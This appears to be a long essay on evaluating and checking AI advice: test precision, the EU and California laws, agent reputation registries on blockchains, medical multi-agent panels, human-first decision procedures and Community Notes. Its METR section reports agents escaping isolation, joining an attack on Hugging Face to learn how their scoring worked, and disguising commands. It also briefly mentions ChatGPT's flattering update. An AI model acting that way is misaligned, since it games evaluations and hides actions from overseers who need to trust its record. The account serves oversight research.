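Testers can measure a model's accuracy much more precisely than a human advisor's. Suppose an advisor is right 90% of the time. A test of 100 independent questions would usually give a result between 84% and 96%, so it could easily fail to distinguish this advisor from one who is right 85% of the time. A test of 10,000 questions would usually give a result between 89.4% and 90.6%. A human advisor such as a surgeon doesn't have time for a test that long, but a provider can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the result applies to every copy.

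A model also retains nothing from a test unless someone saves the conversation, so testers can present the same case twice, whereas a surgeon would recognise it the second time. Testers can ask about an operation in neutral words, then ask again as a patient who badly wants to avoid surgery. Any consistent difference shows how far the patient's hopes affect the advice.

Forecasting tests are slower, because testers must wait for the events to happen. ForecastBench gives a system a preliminary rank once at least 225 of its questions about data such as share prices have been settled, typically about ten days after submission. A place on the main leaderboard takes 50 days.

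### Where track records are little help

Many questions never get a known answer. If a patient has an operation and recovers, nobody can observe whether the same patient would have recovered without it. Forecasting sites avoid this problem by choosing questions that will have clear answers, so success on those questions may not carry over to other advice. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives the harder example of explaining a difficult concept, where an explanation may satisfy readers without making anything clearer. Training a model to give explanations that people like could make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

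One-off strategic decisions leave too little evidence to tell which advisor is more accurate. Suppose one AI advisor gives a treaty a 90% chance of holding, another gives it 60%, and the treaty holds. A leader who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now think there is only a 60% chance that the first was right. Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. If a leader prevents a war by acting on a warning, the warning may look like a mistake.

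A model may also have seen the test questions before, because they often end up in training data. Mathematicians tried to prevent this in a test called First Proof. According to Nature, ten researchers each supplied a problem they had solved but not published. In the first trial, in February 2026, anyone could try the problems on any AI system, so the organisers could not check whether people had helped. Forecasting questions are safer, because nobody knows the answers when the models predict them. But once the answers are known, a later model may learn them in training.

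A provider may replace a model before it has built a useful record. Suppose a model takes 50 days to earn a rank and the provider withdraws it after six months. The rank is available for only about four months, and none of the model's advice on pensions will have had time to prove right or wrong. Testers can test the new model quickly, but only if they have kept their questions secret or can write new ones.

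### Who may inspect an AI model

Testing a model's answers shows how often it is wrong but rarely why. Finding the cause may require the provider's internal records, which few outsiders have a right to see.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers. The Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. Medical advice that contributed to a death could in principle qualify, if the provider found out about it.

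California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans and the extent to which they used outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law focuses on catastrophic risks and loss of control, so it would rarely cover bad advice to one patient. Neither law gives ordinary users or independent researchers a general right to inspect a model.

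### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Most outside inquiries therefore depend on an invitation. The fullest example is from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

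OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access OpenAI provided. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

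The first visits relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. METR estimates that the final data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. They therefore could not repeat what the model did under different conditions, which is one of the advantages of investigating an AI. The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether similar incidents had happened before and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

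OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted. It took no payment, but its free use of OpenAI's models was worth an estimated $400,000. It also needs good relations with AI companies to get this kind of access. The investigators acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. An invited investigator's dependence on AI companies for access could create a milder form of the conflict of interest that credit rating agencies had because they depended on banks for fees.

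The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR analysed them with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the agents under investigation had run. METR found errors in the analysis and thought it sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view too readily. The transcripts were also an imperfect record, because in about 7% of them an agent had disguised a command it ran, although the cases METR found were small experiments.

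A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected to OpenAI's terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and legislation to compel it after serious incidents if companies refuse. METR also wants investigations to go further than this one did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and could take weeks or months.

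Nobody has published an outside investigation of comparable depth into harmful advice from a widely used chatbot. The detailed account of ChatGPT's sycophantic update in April 2025, for example, came from OpenAI itself.

Public collections of incidents have a similar gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records of disclosed incidents and tests. In 380 of them, an AI system acted on its own, so at most 107 involve a person acting on what an AI had written. The registry covers only systems with features such as tools or access to outside information, so it may leave out a harmful answer from a simple chatbot. It also counts a campaign as one record, however many people it harmed. Such a collection can warn developers about kinds of failure, as the anaesthetists' files on insurance claims did, but it cannot show how common bad advice is.

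### A public registry of ratings for AI agents

Audits reach a few large companies. For the many small AI agents whose operators may be unknown, programmers have tried to build a shared reputation system. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for such a system on blockchains, which are public databases that no single organisation controls. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and has three parts:

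- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services.
- The reputation registry stores clients' ratings.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

A client rates an agent by sending a score from a blockchain address, which works like an account number. The client can add labels for what the score measures and link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment. If the client withdraws a rating, the registry marks it as withdrawn but does not erase it. The registry rejects ratings from the address that owns the agent.

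An owner can easily evade that last rule by opening a new address and using it to praise the agent. As Gatta and colleagues point out, the standard also provides no lasting economic identity. An owner can discard an agent with a bad record, or sell one together with its good record.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They flagged reviewers who appeared to be false identities acting in coordination.

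| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

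According to *AgentValve* (2026), the method flags reviewers whose addresses got their first money from the same source, so it may catch some honest people who joined through the same service. But the ratings would be weak evidence even without fraud. Xiong and colleagues found that few came with proof that the reviewer had used the agent. Reviewers also score different things, such as speed or success, and a single rating can change an agent's average a lot.

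The registry has grown since then, but these problems remain. On 1 December 2026, the data company ASPERN counted 911,582 ratings, 34% of them written by ten addresses. About 92% of rated agents had ratings from only one address. TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* examined 374,082 ratings on Base and found that three-quarters concerned a single agent and came from 62 addresses. At the median cost in the table, writing that agent's ratings would have cost less than $800 in total. TrustAgent sells tools for assessing agents, so it benefits from distrust of the registry, but anyone can check its count against the blockchain.

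A large number of ratings is poor evidence that many customers were satisfied, because the ratings may all reflect the opinion of one person, who may own the agent.

People may still be using the agents despite these figures. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* suggests that fees on Ethereum discourage people from recording real transactions there. The trial also provides little evidence about the reputations of large providers, which cannot start again simply by opening a new address.

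#### Attempts to repair agent reputations

Requiring proof of payment would make false ratings more expensive, though owners could still pay their own agents. The proof would show only that someone had bought advice, not that the advice was right. In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems and standards for transactions between agents. Seven offered limited protection against accepting work that did not meet the agreed requirements, and five offered none.

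*AgentValve* instead lets each agent decide how much to risk on others. Suppose honest agents together extend $100 of trust to a fraudster. Even if the fraudster creates a thousand false identities that vouch for one another, those identities have only that $100 to share.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents rate the data sources, tools and services they use. Cairn gives less weight to old ratings and treats scores based on few ratings with caution. In a simple version of this method, every service starts as if it had one good and one bad rating. One good rating then raises its score to 67%, while 98 good ratings out of 100 raise it to 97%. Chard tested Cairn in simulations with liars and colluding reviewers, and in one real application.

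China has tried to make agents' owners traceable instead of relying on ratings. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national identity system that was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. One government agency knows each owner's identity, and another knows which agents belong to which owner code. Businesses see neither, and a legal authority needs information from both agencies to identify an owner. The paper, some of whose authors work for organisations that run the system, argues that a damaged reputation does nothing to compensate a victim, who needs to know whom to sue. It acknowledges that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone, and that the registered owner may be a front for someone else. The paper appeared before the launch, so it contains no results.

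### Proposals from Google DeepMind and Forethought

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, argues that AI systems that gather, assess and spread information merit trust when they are demonstrably competent, make claims that others can show to be wrong, and have good intellectual habits. Competence alone is not enough, because an advisor can avoid being caught out by being vague. "Surgery may help" is almost impossible to disprove, whereas a forecast of an 80% chance of recovery within six weeks can become part of a track record.

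They also propose technical systems that record where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. They worry that people who rely on AI will lose skills and that human review of AI systems will gradually disappear, both of which would weaken error correction.

Forethought focuses on tools that help people work out what is true. It wants outsiders to be able to examine how these tools work and measure how they behave, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. Organisations that can't afford to build such tools could publish evaluations of them instead, which would give larger companies a reason to improve theirs.

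| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Public forecasting records | Metaculus and ForecastBench publish them, mostly for questions settled within months |
| Models trained only on old text, to test forecasting methods on past events | Forethought proposes this but reports no trial |
| Outside examination of how a system works | METR's investigation, by invitation and on an incident that did not involve advice |
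| Records of where information came from | Marchal and colleagues propose these but report no test of whether they improve people's decisions |
| Knowledge sanctuaries | Proposed only |

Good evaluations may arrive too late to change which advisors people use. Forethought calls this "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and popular tools gain more trust, so a mediocre AI advisor that became popular early could keep its lead over better ones. It might also recommend itself and criticise its rivals. Forethought still favours getting some useful tools into use early, because some tool will have the first-mover advantage anyway, and if careful developers waited, less careful ones would take it.

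## Trials of checking AI advice against independent sources

Track records and audits help people choose an advisor, but even a good advisor is sometimes wrong. To catch a mistake in a particular answer, people need either a way to test the answer or another source that would not make the same mistake.

### Panels of AI agents that discuss a medical case

The simplest substitute for a second surgeon's opinion is a second AI's. Some experimental medical systems use a panel of AI agents, with roles such as radiologist or surgeon, that discuss a case and settle on an answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined these discussions in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*.

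The study ran six such systems on six sets of medical questions, half of which included images, for 14,400 cases in total. An AI auditor checked every case for ten common failures without interfering. The list of failures came from 720 earlier discussions, and two clinicians tested it on 360 more. Medical experts rejected 48 of 200 failures that the auditor had flagged, and found six failures among 200 discussions that it had passed. The figures for the most common failures are therefore probably somewhat too high.

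| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| Agents did not use the specialist knowledge their role called for | 42.7% |
| The final answer relied on an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| Agents stated something that the case material did not support | 16.6% |
| A wrong consensus overrode a correct minority | 5.1% |

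The 98.4% figure counts every case in which an agent restated its view at least once, including harmless restatements of right answers. The 16.6% figure is more worrying, because these errors usually appeared at the first reading and often survived later rounds. In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a tissue image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this mistake until the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer.

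More discussion did not stop a panel's wrong consensus from overriding a correct minority. This happened in under 4% of first-round summaries and in 17% to 19% of later ones, although later rounds may also contain harder cases. The panels were more accurate than a single model in some settings, but often less accurate where the single model was already strong.

Zhu and colleagues advise doctors not to treat repeated agreement between agents as a second opinion. A later agent's agreement should count only if it goes back to the case material and adds evidence, points out missing information or challenges an unsupported claim. Lackey similarly argues that agreement matters when people check what they have heard.

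In the discussions the researchers drew their list from, all the agents on a case ran on one model, so each panel was more like one advisor than several. Models from different providers would be somewhat more independent, but their errors are also correlated, and models tend to approve answers they would have given themselves. A patient who wants two AI opinions on back surgery should at least give each model the scan report in a separate conversation, without showing it the other's answer. Even then, the patient may put too much weight on the models' agreement, as participants did when a unanimous panel persuaded them to abandon correct answers.

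### Training models to make different mistakes

Providers could try to build models that rarely fail together. Cohen and colleagues studied how far this is possible when shared failures come from gaps in the training data or random choices made during training.

Only more data can reliably fill the gaps. In the earlier example of a group that makes up one person in 1,000, each additional 2,300 or so people sampled cuts the chance of missing the group entirely to a tenth of what it was. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid needing extra data in this way.

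Separate data sets give the strongest protection. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a particular question wrong, depending on the data it learns from. Three models trained on separate data sets of the same size will all get it wrong only 0.1% of the time, but they need three times as much data. A provider with a fixed amount of data could instead split it between models. Each model would be less accurate, but in theory two models trained on separate halves of the data can both be wrong less often than one model trained on all of it.

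Training several times on the same data avoids the need for separate data sets, but Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a benefit only for "replicable" methods, which give nearly the same answers on different data sets if the random choices stay the same. Suppose such a method gives matching answers to a question 99% of the time and is wrong 5% of the time. Then, on at least 90% of data sets, three runs with fresh random choices will all be wrong together at most 0.8% of the time. However, replicable methods need so much extra data that training on separate data sets is usually more efficient.

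Many AI products adapt the same underlying model, which can undo these gains. In an extreme example, one underlying model in ten has a blind spot that makes every product built on it wrong about a certain question, and the other nine have none. Three products built on the same model will all be wrong 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% for three products built on separate models.

The proofs are about programs that learn to sort things into two categories, and most assume that a perfect rule for sorting them exists. They do not predict how different two chatbots would become. If chatbots make the same mistakes mainly because they share data, a more independent chatbot would need information the others lack, such as hospital records or reporting from places that few websites cover.

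#### Who would pay for diversity

Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no medical questions correctly and another answers 88% correctly, and their errors are independent. Anyone who consults only one model should choose the better one, but if everyone does, they will all be wrong on the same 10% of questions. Both models are wrong on only 1.2% of questions. Someone who asked both and took every disagreement to a doctor would therefore have far fewer undetected errors, although they would need the doctor for almost 20% of questions.

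People who use the second model can notice the first model's mistakes and warn others, so much of the benefit goes to people who never use it. Individual users therefore have little reason to pay for it, much like the firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring. This is true even though separate AI verdicts helped the simulated crowds in Lu and colleagues' study.

An institution that bears the cost of a shared mistake has more reason to pay. A public health service has to treat everyone harmed by the same bad advice, and an insurer might face thousands of claims from one fault. Either could require its doctors or customers to use models with different training data, if providers disclosed enough about that data to show the difference. A government could also fund the public models that Schneier wants, but they would add little diversity if they were trained on the same text as commercial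 ones.

### Getting a human judgement before the AI's advice

A person's own judgment can be an independent source, but it is less independent once they have seen the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

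The researchers used ten existing data sets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, instead of testing the procedure on new participants. They calculated what it would have produced for every possible pair of people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again.

In all ten data sets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was about 4.5 points. People were too reluctant to change their minds when the advice they saw contradicted their own view.

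| When the person and the AI disagreed | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the AI's advice chose the right answer | 34% | 80% |
| The second person, who did not see it, chose the right answer | 71% | 47% |

When the AI was wrong (right-hand column), the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the advice, partly because people often get the same cases wrong as the AI. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If a faulty update suddenly made a model worse, the procedure might therefore let more of the errors through than showing the advice would. However, a hospital that used the procedure could track how often its doctors and the AI disagreed, and a jump after an update would be a warning.

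The procedure also requires fairly accurate people. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a and all their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a.

If the people are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the procedure is right 92.8% of the time. If the people are right only 70% of the time, this falls to 86.8%, and following the AI alone would be better. The two options are equally accurate when the people are right 75% of the time.

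In four of the data sets, some people had received explanations with the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

The main drawback is that the procedure required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A hospital could reserve its most experienced doctors for this role. A patient at home has no such second person, and may not know enough to form a useful judgement before asking an AI.

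### Checking the answer instead of the advisor

Some answers can be tested in a way that does not depend on who gave them. For example, a proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Its result is the same whether a famous professor or an unknown AI wrote the proof. It would reject a faulty step even if every other model would have made the same mistake.

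In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

A proof establishes only what is in its statement. One of Claude's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or show that the programs do what their users want. Someone still has to read the statement and decide whether it is the right one to prove. If an AI writes both the statement and the proof, the proof may be valid but irrelevant.

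An AI's citations allow a weaker check, because a reader who opens a cited source can see whether it supports the answer, but not whether the source is right or whether the AI ignored better evidence. Readers also seldom open the sources, as Pew's study of Google searches found.

| Question | What a user can check | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Can this program crash? | A proof, with a proof checker | Whether the proof covers the way people will use the program |
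| Does this code do what I want? | The code, by running it on test cases | Cases that nobody tested |
| Can I get a refund? | The company's published policy | Whether the company will follow it |
| Should I have back surgery? | Guidelines and studies that the AI cites | Whether they fit this patient, and what would happen without surgery |
| Should I change career? | Facts about pay and vacancies | Almost everything else |

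These checks work best when an answer is hard to find but easy to test. Personal and strategic advice is often easy to give but hard to test. An AI can recommend surgery in seconds, but checking the recommendation requires examining the patient, knowing the patient's wishes and perhaps waiting years to see the result.

### The argument for many competing human intermediaries

When people cannot check an answer themselves, they usually rely on others to check it, such as journalists, campaigners and podcast hosts. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* calls these people knowledge intermediaries because they carry information from experts to the public. It argues that societies should keep many intermediaries who criticise one another, and should treat AI as one more of them instead of as a central judge of what is true.

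The main argument is that a central AI fact-checker rests on circular reasoning. Its designers must know that its method is reliable to know that the claims it rejects are false, but they can't know the method is reliable without already knowing that those claims are false. They can test only a small sample of its decisions, so they need public debate to find the remaining mistakes. If the AI suppresses that debate, they lose the means to correct it.

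Training the AI to follow expert consensus would not solve the problem. Experts sometimes accept a common position for practical reasons while still disagreeing, and their views change. Facts that are almost certain never to change, such as that the Sun is a star, are too few to settle most political questions. Human intermediaries also know how to explain evidence in a way that makes sense to a particular group, a skill many experts lack.

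The circularity argument proves less than it seems to, because it applies equally to human intermediaries. The public cannot tell which journalist is reliable without already knowing which stories are true. People can sometimes escape the circle by waiting to see whether a forecast comes true or by using a proof checker, and these methods also work for checking AI. The argument that specialised intermediaries are generally good is also presented as plausible, without measurements. The case for contestation is stronger, because a mistake is more likely to come to light if someone is free to expose it and has a reason to. This case is strongest against an AI that deletes or hides posts, and weaker against one that only gives its opinion.

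### Community Notes on X

Community Notes, which began in 2021, is a large working example of contestation. Volunteers on X write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Its software uses past ratings to estimate each rater's viewpoint, which closely tracks left and right in politics, and scores each note on the support that those viewpoints do not explain. A note may therefore score higher with a few dozen favorable ratings from both sides than with a thousand from one.

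The notes that appear seem to be good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which 97% of sampled notes on COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues have an interest in the success of Community Notes because they work on it at SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok.

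But Fortune (2025) reported that X had published less than 10% of the 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have also tended to appear only after about 80% of the activity on a post has taken place.

Community Notes' requirement for agreement can block accurate corrections on the most divisive subjects. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and people and AI systems wrote notes, but none won enough support to appear. The requirement therefore keeps errors in published notes rare, but it also leaves many false claims uncorrected.

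#### When AI writes the notes

X began letting AI write notes on posts in September 2025, but only people rate them. Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI's notes more helpful on average, though the difference was smallest among those on the right. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

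X nevertheless showed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowered their scores. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, covers all AI writers up to March 2026 and reports the opposite pattern in raw figures. X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, but the two groups wrote about different posts.

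AI has greatly increased the number of corrections. Miller and colleagues report that X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. AI has also concentrated the writing of notes in a few accounts. According to the news site Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, SpaceXAI's own writer produced 52% of visible notes, and 42% of posts with a visible note had notes only from AI.

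That writer uses two versions of Grok. SpaceXAI trained one on past notes and ratings to write what raters will find helpful, and another model discards drafts that raters seem likely to reject. Training on approval contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. A note needs approval from people with opposing views, so flattering one side does not work. But a mistake that both sides find convincing could still get through, and one company's models could now repeat it across thousands of notes.

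Human raters are the remaining independent check, but their independence is not guaranteed. Indicator cites an estimate that users asked Grok and Perplexity to check facts on X almost 1.4 million times between March and September 2025. A rater who asks Grok whether a note is right may be consulting a model closely related to the one that wrote it.

It is unclear whether AI is driving human writers away. R Street Institute found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. Indicator had reported that the number of active writers was already mostly falling in 2025, so if human output does drop, AI is unlikely to be the only cause. People also still write notes on posts that AI does not cover. In June 2026, 30% of posts with a visible note had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on fast-changing subjects.

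The AI writers also depend on human reporting. Every AI note in R Street's data cited at least one web page, compared with 88% of human notes, and the AI's most common sources included Reuters, the BBC and professional fact-checkers. To be admitted, an AI writer must show that the links open in at least 95% of its notes. This does not establish that the linked pages support the notes. For posts with pictures or video, SpaceXAI's writer also has a model compare screenshots of the post and the source.

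DiResta, who studies election rumours, found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Her AI writer often had to wait for a journalist to publish what an election official had already said in public. An AI may find nothing about a new rumour, such as one based on a video of a poll worker doing something odd, until a person who knows what happened explains it.
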